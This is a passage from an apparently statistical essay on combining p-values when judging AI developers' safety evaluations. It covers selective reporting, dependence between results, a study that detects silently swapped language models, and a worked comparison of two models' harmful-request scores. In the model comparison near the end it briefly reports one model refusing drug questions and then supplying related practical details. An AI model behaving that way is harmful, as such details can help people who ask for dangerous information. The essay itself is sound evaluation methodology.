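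Effect sizes don't solve the problem of unreported results. If a developer publishes only its best comparisons, the average published improvement will overstate the true average, whichever scale the reader uses.

### Dependence, reporting rules and missing totals

Dependence is probably the easiest remaining problem to handle. Evaluations of one fixed model on separate prompts can be independent, and a reader who suspects a shared baseline or grader can check whether the finding still holds if the results have a correlation of, say, 0.2.

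The reporting rule is much harder to determine. Nobody appears to have estimated a selection function for safety evaluations, and developers publish enough unwelcome results to rule out the simplest cut-offs. They may not look at p-values when they decide what to publish, and may care more about whether a score crosses a limit in their own safety policy, whether a whole topic belongs in the card, or whether an example would look bad in a newspaper.

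The standard correction, which discards p-values above 0.05 and multiplies the rest by 20, can fail when a developer publishes only results that meet a policy limit. Suppose the old and new models both give harmful answers to 12% of requests, and the developer publishes a 200-request comparison only if the new model's observed rate is at or below its policy limit of 8%. About one evaluation in 25 will meet the limit by luck. Among the published results with p-values below 0.05, about 10% will be significant after the correction instead of 5%. The correction assumes that published p-values below 0.05 are uniformly distributed when the models don't differ, but comparisons with smaller p-values are more likely to meet the limit.

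Selection by topic breaks a different assumption, that the developer decides separately about each result. Suppose a developer runs 100 evaluations of a model that is no safer, divided into 20 topics of five. If it publishes the five best results, they will almost always be jointly significant. If it must publish a whole topic and picks the one with the smallest combined p-value, the topic's results will be jointly significant 64% of the time. Selecting by topic is less damaging and easier to correct, because the reader can multiply the combined p-value by 20. In the running example, Fisher's p-value would rise from 1.4 in a million to about 3 in 100,000. But the reader would have to know that there were 20 topics and that the developer chose between topics rather than single results.

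If a developer withholds results because they are embarrassing, no obvious formula describes the selection, since two evaluations with the same p-value may differ greatly in how bad their failures look. The limit on the reporting ratio still works if the developer sometimes publishes even its most embarrassing kind of result, but readers have no data for setting that limit.

Neither the law nor current reporting standards require developers to publish the total number of evaluations, and that number is hard to define. Anthropic explains that it saves "snapshots" of a model during training, that outside evaluators test different iterations, and that most results in the card come from the final version. A score from an earlier snapshot should count towards the total if and only if Anthropic could have published it in place of the final one, but readers don't know how many such scores exist.

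### When the tester also combines the p-values

Fisher's test works much better when the people who combine the p-values also run the tests. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect when a company has quietly replaced a language model that customers use over the internet. They had models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, and compared two batches of text with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution.

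They ran this test on the text's word count, emotional tone, and variety of vocabulary, then combined the three p-values with Fisher's test. To measure its sensitivity, they mixed text from two OpenAI models and varied how much the mixture differed between the batches. The table gives the share of differences that each method detected with 11,000 texts per batch.

| Method | 5-point difference in the mixture | 4 points | 3 points |
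|---|---|---|---|
| Word count alone | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Emotional tone alone | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Vocabulary alone | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Fisher's test on all three | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bonferroni correction on all features | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Combining the features did no better than word count alone, and at 3 points it did much worse. With three p-values, Fisher's statistic must reach 12.59 to be significant at the 0.05 level. If tone and vocabulary both have p-values of 0.5, word count needs a p-value of 0.007 or less, whereas 0.05 would be enough if it were tested alone. The advantage of combining is that nobody has to know in advance which feature will change.

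Most of the assumptions hold here. The testers have every p-value, so there is no file-drawer problem. They want to test the global null that nothing has changed, and one changed feature is enough to reject it.

The weak point is the assumption that the three features are independent. Dima and colleagues call them "arguably independent", but all three come from the same texts, and they note that measures of vocabulary are sensitive to a text's length. The three are also the features that did best alone in these comparisons, so if the team picked them for that reason, the detection rates may be too high. A tester can still check for false alarms by comparing two batches from the same model, though an outsider reading a system card cannot. Dima and colleagues ran this check for another feature, how predictable the text is, and found no false alarms for any of the five models.

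### One system card, worked through

The card for Fable 5.1 is a fair test of the corrections because Anthropic gives more detail in it than many developers do. This section compares Fable 5.1 with Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release, on harmful requests without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production. The comparison leaves out separate scores for topics such as disordered eating because those prompts seem to be part of the overall set of single harmful requests.

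| Evaluation | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | p-value for "safer" | p-value for "more harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding, 61 prompts run 10 times | 90.3% | 83.6% | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| Malicious computer use, 112 tasks | 85.71% | 93.75% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Election requests, 300 prompts | 99.67% | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Single harmful requests | 94.67% | 96.34% | over 0.9999 | 6 in a million |
| Child safety conversations | 84% | 86% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
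| Suicide and self-harm conversations | 60% | 69% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Election conversations | 90% | 91% | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The scores are the share of acceptable responses, so higher is better. I calculated the p-values in the first three rows from the published counts. The last four rows have no counts, so I used the margins instead.

A strict reader might use only the three evaluations with counts. Stouffer's test then cannot support the claim that Fable 5.1 is safer, because one of the p-values is 1. Fisher's test gives a combined p-value of 0.010, which is significant. The corrections change this as follows.

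| Correction | What the reader has to guess | Result for "safer" |
|---|---|---|
| None | That nothing is missing | 0.010 |
| Brown's adjustment for dependence | A correlation of 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Discard p-values above 0.05, multiply the rest by 20 | That all significant improvements had the same chance of publication | 0.005 |
| Limit on the reporting ratio | A ratio of 10 | 0.058 (significant up to a ratio of 8) |
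| Fisher bound for a known total | A total of 7 | 0.27 |
| Bonferroni | A total of 7 | 0.002 |
| Average of e-values, using 1/(2√p) | A total of 3 | Not significant (11, needs 20) |

The total of 7 counts only the comparisons in the first table, so the true total is at least 7. The Fisher bound fails even when it accounts only for evaluations that Anthropic published. Bonferroni does better because the whole finding comes from one result, the improvement on malicious coding requests.

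Every row of that table also depends on treating the ten answers to each coding prompt as independent. If the models always gave the same answer to the same prompt, Fisher's combined p-value would be 0.67 before any correction for unreported results.

There are smaller guesses as well. Opus 5's score on computer use averages runs with and without extended reasoning, while Fable 5.1 always uses it, so their conditions differed. Another model's score on the same 112 tasks, 84.68%, doesn't match any whole number of tasks, which suggests some runs are missing or the tasks don't all count equally.

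The conclusion reverses when the reader includes the four evaluations without counts. Across all seven evaluations, Fisher's p-value for "safer" rises to 0.17, and its p-value for "more harmful" falls from 0.18 to 0.0002. A reader who used only the three evaluations with published counts would therefore have concluded that Fable 5.1 had improved on at least one evaluation, and would have missed strong evidence that it had got worse on another.

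The finding of greater harm is also less vulnerable to selective reporting, since a developer that wanted to look good would withhold such evidence. But combining the p-values adds very little, because nearly all the evidence comes from the evaluation of single harmful requests. That result alone would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for more than 8,000 evaluations.

A random-effects average, the simplest kind of hierarchical model, is a more useful summary. Taking the cautious view of the coding prompts, it puts Fable 5.1 about 1.2 percentage points behind Opus 5, with a 95% interval from 2.4 points behind to 0.1 ahead. But the average is hard to interpret because it mixes election requests that both models nearly always handle well with conversations about suicide that both often handle badly.

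Anthropic's commentary is more informative than these numbers. Most of the gap on single harmful requests came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse and then give related practical details. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly, and many of the answers it counted as failures actively discouraged drug use. The instructions the model receives on claude.ai removed most of the problem.
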